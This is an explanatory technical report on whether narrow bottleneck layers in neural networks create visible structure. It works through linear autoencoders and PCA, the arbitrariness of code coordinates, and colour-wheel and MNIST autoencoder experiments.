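# Narrow bottleneck layers in neural networks: do they create structure, and do they make it visible?

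## What a narrow linear layer is and what it limits

An artificial neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has adjusted, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in the new list is a unit, and the number that a given input produces there is the unit's activation. A bottleneck is a layer with far fewer units than the layers around it, often only two or three. Engineers build bottlenecks to compress data, and researchers also build them because two or three numbers per input are easy to plot. In these plots, the inputs of each class can form a cluster, and the clusters can lie in a ring or at the corners of a polygon. A narrow layer often limits less than its small number of units suggests, and what it does limit determines whether such a plot directly shows how the network represents the classes.

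### Points, linear maps and rank

Two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and 500 activations are the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls such a space the representation space. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, a draft textbook chapter, describe each layer as a map that moves these points. A linear step stretches, rotates or squashes the whole set of points. A ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so (2, −3) moves to (2, 0). Their worked example is a classifier, a network that assigns inputs to classes, with two units in every layer. During training, its layers come to move the points of one class towards (1, 0) and those of the other towards (0, 1).

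No layer in that example is wider than two units, so every plot shows the exact activations. For a large image network, Torralba and colleagues needed a separate algorithm to reduce 38,400 dimensions to two, and they warn that the result is "just a rough view". A two-unit layer can be plotted without such an algorithm.

A linear layer computes weighted sums, may add constants, and applies no ReLU or other nonlinearity to the result. For example, one linear map turns three numbers (a, b, c) into two, (a + b, c). The inputs (1, 2, 5) and (2, 1, 5) both map to (3, 5), so the rest of the network computes the same result for both. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, which is two here. A linear map from d numbers to k units has rank at most k, so it erases at least d − k directions. In the example, the erased direction is (1, −1, 0), because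 raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

### Encoders, decoders and some tools

The part of a network before the bottleneck is the encoder, the part after it is the decoder, and the few numbers between them are the code. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. MIT's *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)*, a chapter of course notes, describes it as an encoder from d numbers to k and a decoder from k back to d. Training minimises the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between input and reconstruction, so if (3, 5) comes back as (2, 5), the error is 1. If k equals d, the network could simply copy its input and learn nothing about the data, but if k is much smaller, it needs a shorter description. For images of handwritten digits, the notes suggest that this description might consist of the digit, its rotation and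 the thickness of the stroke, though they add that nothing guarantees this.

A classifier can also have an encoder and a code, but it outputs one score per class instead of a reconstruction. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Two tools for examining activations, principal components and linear probes, come up repeatedly in this report. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, in order of variance. If one plots the height and arm span of many people, the points form a long thin cloud. The first principal component runs along the cloud and the second runs across it, so a person's position along the first gives most of the information about their size. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher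 fits to a trained network's activations without changing the network. For example, a researcher might record a language model's activations at many nouns and look for a weighted sum that is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. If the probe succeeds on new nouns, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model's later layers may not use it.

### The limit with a linear decoder, and without one

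Suppose the decoder is linear and the code has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Every output then has the form b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where b, d₁ and d₂ are fixed lists of numbers that the network has learned. For an image of 784 pixels, all possible reconstructions lie on one flat sheet in a space of 784 dimensions. However complex the encoder is, it only determines the position on that sheet. A classifier that computes ten scores linearly from two numbers is limited in the same way. If the code has k numbers, a linear decoder's outputs span at most k dimensions around the fixed point b. This is the only firm limit that follows from the number of units alone.

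This limit disappears once the encoder and decoder can be nonlinear. For example, a single unit can store 0.12 and 0.34 without loss by interleaving their decimals to get 0.1324. The digits in odd places give back the first number, and those in even places give back the second. The same method works for hundreds of numbers. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes a simpler scheme, in which a powerful enough encoder assigns each training example its own number and the decoder maps that number back to the example. This one-dimensional code would allow perfect reconstruction on the training set, but the network would have learned nothing useful about the data. The chapter adds that this does not happen in practice.

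Language models are a less contrived example. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue that different prompts give different hidden states, which are lists of numbers of fixed length, so one can recover the prompt exactly from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof needs some conditions, all of which hold for the model GPT-2. But the last step, from hidden state to next-word scores, is linear, and the width of the hidden state limits which probability distributions over words the model can produce, even if that state identifies the entire prompt. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck.

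### Where the pressure comes from

Counting dimensions rules out little, but narrow layers still matter, partly because of noise. The interleaved code is fragile. The code 0.1999 decodes to 0.19 and 0.99, while 0.2000 decodes to 0.20 and 0.00, so an error of 0.0001 in the code changes the second number from 0.99 to 0.00. In *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020) consider only encoders and decoders that stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, and ask how small the worst reconstruction error can be with n numbers. They compare this error with the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls cover the data, because naming one of those balls takes n bits. As the code grows, the error of stable schemes essentially cannot shrink faster than that radius. With ordinary Euclidean distance, 26n numbers and a stretching factor of two are enough to bring the error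 within three times the radius. Requiring stability, rather than only continuity, therefore means that extra numbers improve accuracy at roughly the same rate as extra bits.

Requiring the code to be continuous imposes its own limit, which depends on the shape of the data. A circle is one-dimensional, but no continuous code that uses one number per point can reconstruct every point accurately. Let f be any such code for a unit circle, and consider the difference between f at a point and f at the opposite point. Moving halfway round the circle reverses the sign of this difference, so it must be zero somewhere, which means that two opposite points share a code. The decoder returns the same output for both, and they lie two units apart, so at least one reconstruction is off by one unit or more. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, prove a general version of this bound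 for closed shapes and codes of matching dimension. They also prove that the large errors can be confined to an arbitrarily small part of the data, and that the average squared error can be made arbitrarily small.

Their experiment shows how a trained network handles this problem. They used 1,000 points on two interlocked circles in three-dimensional space. The encoder and decoder each had three layers of 128 ReLU units, with a single linear unit between them. After 5,000 passes through the data, the reconstruction was good nearly everywhere, but the network had cut each circle open, and the errors were large in two small regions around the cuts. Other runs gave different results, and in one the code broke a circle into separate pieces. A plot of the code would show line segments with ends, although the circles have none. The narrow layer created these ends, and chance in training determined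 where they fell.

That variation between runs suggests that the remaining pressure comes from what gradient descent can find. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error a little. Kvalheim and Sontag note that their positive theorem shows only that a good code exists, and that training may settle on a worse one or fail to converge. Similarly, a network's weights might approximate decimal interleaving, but small steps are poorly suited to finding a code that jumps at every change of digit. One would expect training to favour smoother arrangements, although no theorem about width implies that it will. This preference is probably a large part of why narrow codes so often look orderly when plotted.

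### Dimensions against bits

The information bottleneck, which is often confused with a narrow layer, is a training objective that limits mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. It does not limit the number of units. A layer of 1,024 on-off units with exactly one on at a time spans 1,024 dimensions but carries at most ten bits. A single unit has only one dimension, but it could carry any number of bits if it held a real number with unlimited precision.

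Precision connects the number of dimensions to the number of bits. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (Migliore, 2026), a study of radio fields determined by a few control settings, gives the standard counting rule. Locating a point on a smooth d-dimensional surface to within a distance ε takes about d × log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a term for the size of the surface. Two numbers between 0 and 1, each read to two decimals, distinguish 10,000 cases, or about 13.3 bits. One number read to four decimals distinguishes the same 10,000, so it can hold both numbers with their digits interleaved. Removing units therefore removes bits when noise fixes the precision. If nothing fixes it, a narrow layer can lose dimensions and keep all the information, so a two-unit layer is not by itself evidence that a network has discarded anything.

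### Three set-ups and two questions

Plots of two or three numbers per input look much alike, but they come from at least three different network arrangements. In one of these, the full bottleneck, every path from input to output crosses the narrow layer. Bau observes that each layer in a simple feedforward network "fully determines" everything computed after it, so the narrow layer's values must contain whatever the output depends on. Distances and angles in the plot may still mislead, because later layers can undo any stretching or rotation of those values.

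Reserved channels are a few units, say three in a layer of 512, that a designer trains to carry particular information. The other 509 units are still available, so the rest of the network may compute the month from them without using the reserved three, even if those three represent the months as a perfect ring.

To make a fitted projection, a researcher takes a trained network and picks two directions in a wide layer, using principal components or a bottleneck probe (a probe that must make its predictions from a few learned directions). This involves no narrow layer in the network, and because the projection is fitted after training, it cannot have caused anything inside the network. But it can make structure look more prominent than it is, because the fitting procedure selects directions with large variance or well-separated classes.

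One question for every case that follows is whether the narrow layer caused the structure. To check, one can train the same network with a wide layer in its place and see whether the structure persists. It may well persist, since training can discard directions even without a narrow layer. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that shallow networks can learn to be insensitive to irrelevant linear directions in their input.

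The plot alone cannot show whether the network uses the structure that appears in it. A causal test can check this by editing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as the proposed reading predicts. For a simple version, MIT's notes suggest raising or lowering one number of the code and watching the decoder's output. If the network does use a ring of months to represent the month, moving a point from January's place to February's should change its answer from January to February.

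## Linear autoencoders: the bottleneck keeps what varies most

A linear autoencoder, the simplest full bottleneck, has no nonlinearity in its encoder or decoder. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that under squared error, the best linear autoencoder with k bottleneck units keeps the first k principal components of its data. Training uses no class labels, so a plot of the code shows classes only if they differ along the directions in which the data vary most.

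### The loss and a sketch of the proof

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers, with the average input already subtracted. Let W and D be the tables of weights of the encoder and decoder, so that the code is Wx and the reconstruction is DWx. Training minimises

E(W, D) = Σ ‖x − DWx‖²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a list's entries. Subtracting the average changes nothing important. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that a linear autoencoder with added constants (biases) is equivalent to one without them on centred data.

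We can find the best weights by first holding D fixed. The decoder's possible outputs form a flat sheet, and the best output for each input is the nearest point on that sheet, its perpendicular projection. The autoencoder produces this point when the encoder's weights are W = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. The loss is then the total squared distance from the data to the sheet.

By Pythagoras, the squared length of an input equals the squared length of its projection plus its squared distance from the sheet. The input's squared length doesn't depend on the sheet, so the sheet with the smallest error also captures the most variance.

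The best k-dimensional sheet contains the first k principal components. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the components, from largest to smallest. A sheet captures a variance of c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + …, where each weight c is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of that component's direction lies in the sheet. The weights add up to k, so the sum is largest when the first k weights are 1 and the others are 0. The average error is then the sum of the variances left out.

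Kunin and colleagues get the same result in one line from the Eckart–Young theorem, a 1936 result about approximating matrices. Baldi and Hornik's derivation is longer because they also wanted to know whether gradient descent could get stuck at a worse solution. They found that the error surface is flat at every choice of k components, not only the best one. There can be many such choices. *Squeezing an image through a bottleneck*, a university web demonstration, cuts an image into patches of 64 numbers and reduces each patch to k numbers. With k = 8, there are more than four billion ways to choose the components.

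All but one of these flat points are saddles, from which some small change in the weights lowers the error. Suppose the sheet contains a component with variance λ but leaves out one with a larger variance μ. Tilting the sheet towards the missing component by a small amount ε lowers the average error by ε²(μ − λ)/(1 + ε²), which is positive however small the tilt. Gradient descent may slow down near a saddle, though Baldi and Hornik thought it unlikely to stay there in practice. Baldi's follow-up paper, *Linear Learning*, extended the result to any stack of linear layers, with k replaced by the width of the narrowest layer.

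The theorem identifies a single best sheet only if component k has greater variance than component k + 1. If their variances are equal, several sheets fit the data equally well.

### Why the shape of the plot is partly arbitrary

The theorem determines the sheet, but not the coordinates that the network uses on it. Suppose A is an invertible k × k matrix, which represents a linear change of coordinates that can be undone. If the encoder W is replaced by AW and the decoder D by DA⁻¹, the reconstruction is DA⁻¹AWx = DWx. Every output and the loss stay the same, but the plotted codes change from Wx to AWx.

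The change can be large. Suppose two inputs have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle and about 1.41 apart. If A turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁ + 0.9z₂, 0.1z₂), the codes become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are about 0.14 apart and at an angle of roughly 6 degrees. The inputs would look unrelated in a plot of the first codes and nearly identical in a plot of the second, even though the two networks compute the same function. Angles, lengths and the directions of the axes therefore mean nothing by themselves.

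After every such change, points that coincide still coincide, straight lines stay straight, and two classes that a line can separate remain separable. A circle can become any ellipse, but the points on it keep their cyclic order. Three class means that form an equilateral triangle can become any other triangle, so their equal spacing is not evidence about the network.

Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a matrix A that looks random. They thought this was why earlier simulations had not shown the connection with principal components, and why the work seemed evenly spread over the hidden units.

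Training often adds an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the loss, and this removes much of the freedom. Kunin and colleagues proved that the penalty leaves only rotations and reflections free and makes the decoder the transpose of the encoder. A strong penalty also removes components from the code altogether, starting with those of lowest variance. In 2018, Plaut had published a theorem and experiments in which a trained linear autoencoder seemed to recover the principal components themselves, which the argument above rules out. Kunin and colleagues found that the training code had included an L2 penalty, which explained the result. Plaut's theorem was retracted after they wrote to him.

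Designers can get a similar effect by forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), any set of perpendicular unit directions in the best sheet is then optimal. Fixing the individual axes requires a further change, such as penalising the units unequally or changing the loss. *PCAE* (2026) notes that these methods recover the components exactly in the linear case but do not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders.

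A researcher can also correct the plot after training. Standard procedures such as Gram–Schmidt turn any set of directions spanning a sheet into perpendicular unit directions spanning the same sheet (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). If the researcher applies such a procedure to the decoder and adjusts the codes to match, distances in the plot equal distances between reconstructions.

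The activations in a wide layer can change by much more than a linear change of coordinates without changing the network's output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied linear networks whose hidden layer is not a bottleneck. They trained on items in a hierarchy of categories and found weights that solve the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. This works because a wide layer can carry information that the output does not need, and the later weights can ignore or cancel it. They also rearranged the activations of 1,024 digit images in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

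If the data vary in at least k directions, the code of an optimal k-unit linear autoencoder is an invertible linear map of the first k principal components and contains nothing else. In this case, a narrow layer makes a plot of the code easier to interpret, because everything in the plot affects the output.

Braun and colleagues also asked what would make the geometry of a wide layer meaningful. If the weights are as small as the task allows, the data determine the similarities between items. Minimising the hidden activations together with the output weights also lets the data determine the similarities, but produces different ones. Robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions of this second kind. Robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data leave the geometry largely undetermined, so a network's accuracy is a poor reason to trust the distances between items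 in its hidden layer.

### A case in which the classes vanish

Suppose points on a plane belong to two equally common classes. On axis 2, the class means are +1 and −1, and the variance within each class is 0.1. On axis 1, both classes have mean 0 and variance 25. The two axes are uncorrelated within each class. The total variance along axis 2 is the variance of the class means plus the variance within each class, or 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

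A one-unit linear autoencoder can keep only one direction, and it keeps axis 1 because that gives an average squared error of 1.1, compared with 25 for axis 2. The code preserves 96% of the variance but no information about class, so no classifier could use it to beat chance. If the points follow normal distributions, the sign of a point's axis 2 coordinate would be enough to identify its class with fewer than one error in 1,000.

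The outcome depends on the data's scale. If axis 1 were recorded in units ten times as large, its variance would fall to 0.25 and the autoencoder would keep axis 2, so the plot would show two clusters. Moving the class means out to ±5 would have the same effect, since axis 2 would then have variance 25.1. In both cases, the clusters would appear because the difference between the classes had become the largest source of variance, not because the network had learned anything about classes.

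What the bottleneck keeps also depends on the loss. Baldi and Hornik's theorem covers networks trained to predict any target y from x, and the bottleneck in such a network keeps the first k principal components of the best linear predictions of y. If the target is the class label, +1 or −1, only axis 2 helps to predict it, so the same single unit, trained on the same points, would show the classes clearly.

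Real photographs behave somewhat like the example. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained image classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. Test accuracy was 45% when they kept only the high-variance directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only low-variance directions that explain 20% of it. The directions that matter least for reconstruction were therefore more useful for recognising objects, although the high-variance directions still carried a good deal of class information.

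For images without backgrounds, however, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification largely agreed even when the code had only 20% as many dimensions as the input. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes reduced the agreement. Clear classes in an autoencoder's plot of simple images are therefore weak evidence that the method would find classes in ordinary photographs.

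Some structure does not show up in variances. The solution of a linear autoencoder depends only on the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each input number and how each pair varies together. Two datasets with the same covariance matrix therefore have the same best sheet, even if one forms clusters and the other a featureless cloud. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that the covariance matrix does not reveal. A one-unit linear autoencoder aligns with the direction of largest variance and overlaps with the hidden direction no more than a random guess would, while nonlinear autoencoders can learn it. Principal components also fail to show the relevant structure in the BlueDot puzzle, a 2026 interpretability exercise covered in a later section.

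### A case in which categories appear

The same rule can also produce categories that nobody asked for. Take four items in two pairs, and train a linear network to output six properties for each. One property belongs to each pair and one to each item:

| Item | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
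| Oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs are one-hot, so each item has its own input unit, set to 1 for that item and 0 otherwise. Since the inputs don't encode any resemblance between canaries and salmon, any similarity in the code must come from the properties.

The singular values of this table play the role that variances played above. Each belongs to a pattern across the items, and its square gives the weight of that pattern in the properties. We can find the squares by counting shared properties. Each item has two properties, sharing one with its partner and none with the other pair. The pattern "canary plus salmon" therefore has a squared singular value of 2 + 1 = 3, and "canary minus salmon" has 2 − 1 = 1. The plants give the same two values, so the four squared singular values are 3, 3, 1 and 1.

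A two-unit bottleneck without biases keeps the two patterns with value 3 and loses both differences. The canary and the salmon get the same code, as do the oak and the rose, so the plot shows only two points. For either animal, the network outputs 1 for "moves" and ½ each for "flies" and "swims", which is the average of the two correct answers. The total squared error is 2, the sum of the two discarded values.

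If the autoencoder has biases, they account for the average item, and the squared singular values of what remains are 3, 1, 1 and 0. One unit is now enough to separate animals from plants. A second unit reduces the error by the same amount whether it splits the animals or the plants. Depending on the starting weights, the plot might separate the canary from the salmon and merge the oak with the rose, do the reverse, or split both pairs partially. A reader could easily mistake this effect of the starting weights for a fact about animals and plants.

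The categories are present even without the narrow layer. If the network has four hidden units, enough to get every property right, and uses the smallest weights that do so, the canary and the salmon are about 1.41 apart, and each is about 1.65 from either plant. The narrow layer removed what distinguished the members of each pair, so the two animals ended up with the same representation, as did the two plants. This made the modest difference in distance between categories much easier to see.

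### The order in which deep linear networks learn distinctions

Singular values also determine what a wide linear network learns first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks like the one above, with two layers of weights that learn the properties of items. They assumed small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Under these conditions, each pattern is learned separately, and one with singular value s takes a time of about

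t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where ε is its small starting strength and τ is a constant set by the learning rate. In the example of four items, the singular values are √3 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the network learns the broad distinction after about 4.3τ and the finer ones after about 6.9τ.

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network with two layers of weights learns stronger patterns first. Let s be the strength of a pattern in the data, a its strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second, so that the network's output contains the product ab. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). While both are tiny, each slows the other's growth, and they grow exponentially at a rate set by s. A stronger pattern can therefore finish growing while a weaker one has barely started. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear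 dynamics of learning* (2013) had already described the resulting error curve, with long plateaus followed by rapid drops. A network with a single layer of weights has no such product and learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

Saxe and colleagues applied this to eight items whose features they generated along an evolutionary tree. Broad branches had larger singular values than fine ones, so the network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. They also constructed similarity patterns in which finer categories have larger singular values, and the network learns those categories first, so the order comes from the data.

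Halfway through training, the wide network makes the same mistakes that the network with a two-unit bottleneck still makes when training ends. In the four-item example, it has learned the two broad patterns but not yet the differences, so it outputs ½ for "flies" when shown a salmon. Saxe and colleagues found the same temporary error in a similar example, where the prediction that a salmon can fly rises and later falls. They tracked training time, not layer width, so the parallel with bottlenecks is an inference, but the mathematics supports it.

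Rings can emerge this way as well as hierarchies. Saxe and colleagues showed that if items lie on a ring and neighbours tend to share features, the patterns are waves around the ring, ordered from slowest to fastest. For the twelve hours on a clock face, the slowest waves apart from the constant pattern are a sine and a cosine that each go round once, with equal singular values. A two-unit linear layer with biases would keep only these two, and the hours would fall in order on a circle, or on an ellipse after a change of coordinates. The ring would come from the similarities in the data, and a wide network that started from small weights would learn the same two waves first.

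## Nonlinear autoencoders with two-number codes: digits and colours

The reconstructions of a linear autoencoder with two bottleneck units must all lie on a flat sheet. Nonlinear layers on both sides of the bottleneck let that sheet bend, so a two-number code can fit curved data much more closely. However, there is no counterpart of Baldi and Hornik's theorem to determine which code such a network will learn, and most of the evidence comes from trained examples.

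### Handwritten digits in two numbers

The best-known early example comes from Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*. They used MNIST, which includes 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Their encoder had layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units, followed by a two-unit code layer, and the decoder used the same sizes in reverse. The code units were linear, and all the other units were logistic, meaning they squash their weighted sums into the range from 0 to 1. For a pixel of brightness p and a reconstruction q, the loss was −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. Training did not use the digit labels.

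Networks this deep were hard to train in 2006. When Hinton and Salakhutdinov started a similar network from small random weights, it made no progress and returned the average training image for every input. They therefore pretrained the layers one at a time, treating each as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that learns to generate patterns like those in its data. After 50 passes through the data for each layer, they joined the layers into an autoencoder and trained the whole network for 200 more passes. Changing the pretraining settings did not significantly change the final results, so pretraining seems mainly to have provided a workable starting point.

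The nonlinear layers improved reconstruction. In one test, each image showed a curve drawn through three random points, so six numbers were enough to specify it. The autoencoder's six-number code gave an average squared error of 1.44 per image, while 18 principal components gave 5.90. For digits, with 30-number codes, the autoencoder's error was 3.00 and that of principal components was 13.87.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov plotted the autoencoder's two-number codes for 500 images of each digit and judged the plot a better visualisation than one of the first two principal components. They judged this by eye, gave no separation score, and did not list in the text which digits stood apart and which overlapped. Some overlap seems likely between digits such as 4 and 9, which can differ by only a few pixels.

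They did measure something similar for text, using posts from 20 Usenet newsgroups. For a given post, they retrieved the posts with the most similar codes and counted how many came from the same newsgroup. With two numbers per post, the autoencoder did better than latent semantic analysis, a text method based on principal components, and better than local linear embedding, a nonlinear method. Compared with a plot, this is firmer evidence that neighbouring codes can share a topic even when training uses no topic labels.

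### Why similar images tend to get nearby codes

Suppose four images consist of a single pixel each, with values 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the decoder can produce only two different outputs. If 0 and 1 share one output, and 10 and 11 share the other, the best outputs are 0.5 and 10.5 and the total squared error is 1. Pairing 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 instead raises the lowest possible total to 100. Under any limit that forces images to share outputs, grouping similar images therefore reduces the error.

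A real decoder can produce far more than two outputs, but if its weights are moderate, its output changes gradually as the code changes. Neighbouring codes then produce similar images, so the reconstruction error is lowest when similar images have neighbouring codes. A smooth encoder also tends to give similar images neighbouring codes, because a small change in the pixels changes the code only slightly.

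Suppose the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor K and the decoder by at most a factor L. The codes of two images x and x′ are then at most K‖x − x′‖ apart, which keeps the codes of similar images close together. If the network reconstructs both images perfectly, their codes are also at least ‖x − x′‖/L apart, which keeps the codes of different images apart.

Neither K nor L appears in the loss, which compares only inputs and reconstructions. If the encoder and decoder are flexible enough, any invertible change to the code, linear or not, leaves the loss the same. For example, the encoder could rotate each code about the origin by an angle in radians equal to its distance from the origin. A compact cluster between distances 4 and 6 would become a spiral arm covering about 115 degrees. If the decoder reversed the rotation first, every reconstruction would stay the same. Training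 probably avoids most such codes, even though the loss doesn't penalize them.

"Similar" here also means similar pixel by pixel, as the loss function measures it. A thin 1 shares almost no ink with a copy of itself shifted three pixels to the right, while a 4 may share most of its ink with a 9. Hinton and Salakhutdinov similarly noted that, for their face images, squared pixel error did not fully reflect how well the autoencoder reconstructed perceptually important details. Digit classes can form groups in a code learned without labels because, in MNIST, images of the same digit tend to have ink in the same places.

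### A colour wheel from two units

Colours are a useful second case because the input has only three dimensions, so we can work out its geometry exactly. *Experiment 1.2*, a public notebook, describes a network with layers of 3, 16, 2, 16 and 3 units. Its inputs are RGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each from 0 to 1. The author wanted to know whether a two-unit bottleneck would make the network arrange colours by hue, as on a colour wheel.

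The training set contained 538 fully saturated colours, which have no grey or white mixed in. They covered 269 hues in one-degree steps, each at brightness 0.9 and 1. The author withheld the other 91 hues, from teal to blue. After 500 updates, each using the whole training set, the mean squared error was 0.0162. The plotted codes formed a circle with the hues in their usual order and a gap between teal and blue. According to the author, the circle's orientation varied between runs, but the order and the gap did not.

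The network's design forces the codes onto a circle. It divides each code by its length before passing it to the decoder, so every code lies at distance 1 from the origin whatever the network has learned. The author acknowledges that this normalisation probably helped, and *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, an overview of the series, says the network needed it to find the wheel.

Normalisation also leaves only one free number, the angle, so brightness and hue have to share it. We can calculate the angles of the three codes that the notebook prints. Raising the brightness of pure red from 0.9 to 1 moves its code from about −42.7 degrees to −44.1 degrees. Shifting the hue of the darker red one degree towards yellow moves its code about 1.0 degree in the opposite direction. A position on this wheel therefore does not give the hue exactly, because making a red brighter has the same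 effect on the angle as slightly changing its hue.

The plot has a gap at the missing hues because it includes only colours from the training set. A lookup table with one entry per training colour would have the same gap, so the gap doesn't support the author's interpretation that the network was learning structure and not just memorising colours. A better test would pass the withheld hues through the trained network and check whether their codes fill the gap in order and whether the decoder reconstructs them.

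The remaining finding is the order of the hues. To judge how much the network contributed to it, we need to know what order the inputs already had. With RGB values as coordinates in a cube, the fully saturated colours at brightness 1 run along six of its edges, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Viewed along the diagonal from black to white, this path is a regular hexagon with the hues already in order.

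### Three missing controls

The notebook doesn't compare the network with a random projection, an untrained encoder or a network without normalisation. We can work out what a random projection would do to the complete set of hues at brightness 1. If we measure each colour from mid-grey, a random linear map from three numbers to two erases one direction, (a, b, c). The hues keep their order around the centre exactly when a + b, b + c and a + c all have the same sign. This is true for half of all directions, so a random projection has an even chance of producing a colour wheel, and one plot with the hues in order is weak evidence of learning. The same order in every run would be better evidence, but the author doesn't say how many runs there were.

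An untrained encoder is a different control, because it has its own hidden layer and does not centre the colours on mid-grey. The notebook saved codes every 50 epochs, starting just after the first update, but plotted only the last set. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a post on a later experiment from the same project, gives some idea of what the early codes might look like. It follows a network with a four-unit code through training. At step 0, all the colours lay near a single point. By about step 200, training had spread them into their first recognisable shape, which was something like the RGB cube, the shape of the input.

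The table below compares the notebook's network with the best two-unit linear autoencoder, to show what two units could do without normalisation. Only the trained network's error comes from the notebook. The other errors can be calculated from the notebook's set of colours.

| How the colours are reconstructed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The average colour for every input | 0.16 |
| The trained network with a normalised code | 0.0162 |
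| The best two-unit linear autoencoder | 0.008 |
| The exact hue, with brightness fixed at 0.95 | 0.001 |

The trained network removed about 90% of the error that comes from always guessing the average colour, but its remaining error was still twice that of the best linear autoencoder, probably because the linear code has two free numbers instead of one and because 500 updates is a short training run. The linear autoencoder would also show the hues in order. The direction it discards is within about 8 degrees of the black-to-white diagonal, so its plot would be a slightly distorted hexagon with a piece missing. The narrow layer can therefore put the hues in order without nonlinear layers or normalisation, as long as it discards roughly the right direction, and minimising squared error is enough to select that direction.

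### Wider codes and added losses

The later notebooks widened the code and replaced the built-in normalisation with extra terms in the loss. In *Experiment 1.3*, the code has three units. One added term penalises codes whose length differs from 1, and another penalises use of the third unit. The author trained the network in five stages, starting with 12 pure hues and ending with 3,600 colours at ten levels of brightness, and reduced the penalty on the third unit to zero during training. The wheel formed mainly in the first two units, while darker colours moved inwards and along the third unit, forming a cone or dome.

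The extra unit let the code represent brightness, but it also removed the compression, since a three-unit code can copy the three RGB values. The fully saturated colours already form a pyramid in the RGB cube. They fill the three faces that meet at the black corner, with the brightest hues around the rim and the darker ones towards the tip. Copying the input would therefore give something close to a cone with dark colours near its apex. The added terms account for the alignment of the wheel with the first two units, and probably for some of the rounding. The author found the final shape very sensitive to settings such as the weights of these terms.

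When the training data include pale and grey colours as well, the project uses four units, because colours vary in three ways and keeping every code at length 1 takes away one degree of freedom. In the network described in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, bright saturated colours again form a wheel in the first two units. The authors point out that they never explicitly told the model to arrange the hues in a circle, but they added one loss term that pulls these colours towards the plane of the first two units and another that pulls all codes towards length 1. Together, these terms pull the bright colours towards a circle of radius 1 in that plane, and a third term helps spread them around it by pushing codes apart. As in the two-unit network, the losses prescribed the circle but not the order of the hues.

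It is harder to say what each of these terms contributed. *Experiment 1.8* trains networks with all 31 combinations of one or more of five added terms, but runs each combination only once, from the same random seed. It leaves out the case with no added terms, which would show what a four-unit layer does alone. The author describes one of the terms as making the wheel circular "rather than hexagonal", which fits the hexagon in the RGB cube. The author predicted that no colour wheel would be visible in *Experiment 2.5*, which drops the term that holds bright hues to a plane.

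The staged training seems to have contributed little. In *Experiment 1.7*, the author was unsure whether the stages or the added losses had produced the earlier colour wheels, so trained the network on the full range of colours from the start. A later post about the project, *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, reports that this gave better representations and more stable training. According to the post, the added losses were meant to make the network represent colours by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue.

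### Which factor lies on which axis

Without such additions, there is no general reason for a network to give hue its own units. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a strong version of this for data generated from two or more statistically independent factors. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as an object's size, changes only one number in the code. They showed that infinitely many invertible maps can mix the factors so that every new number depends on every old one, while the new numbers have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones.

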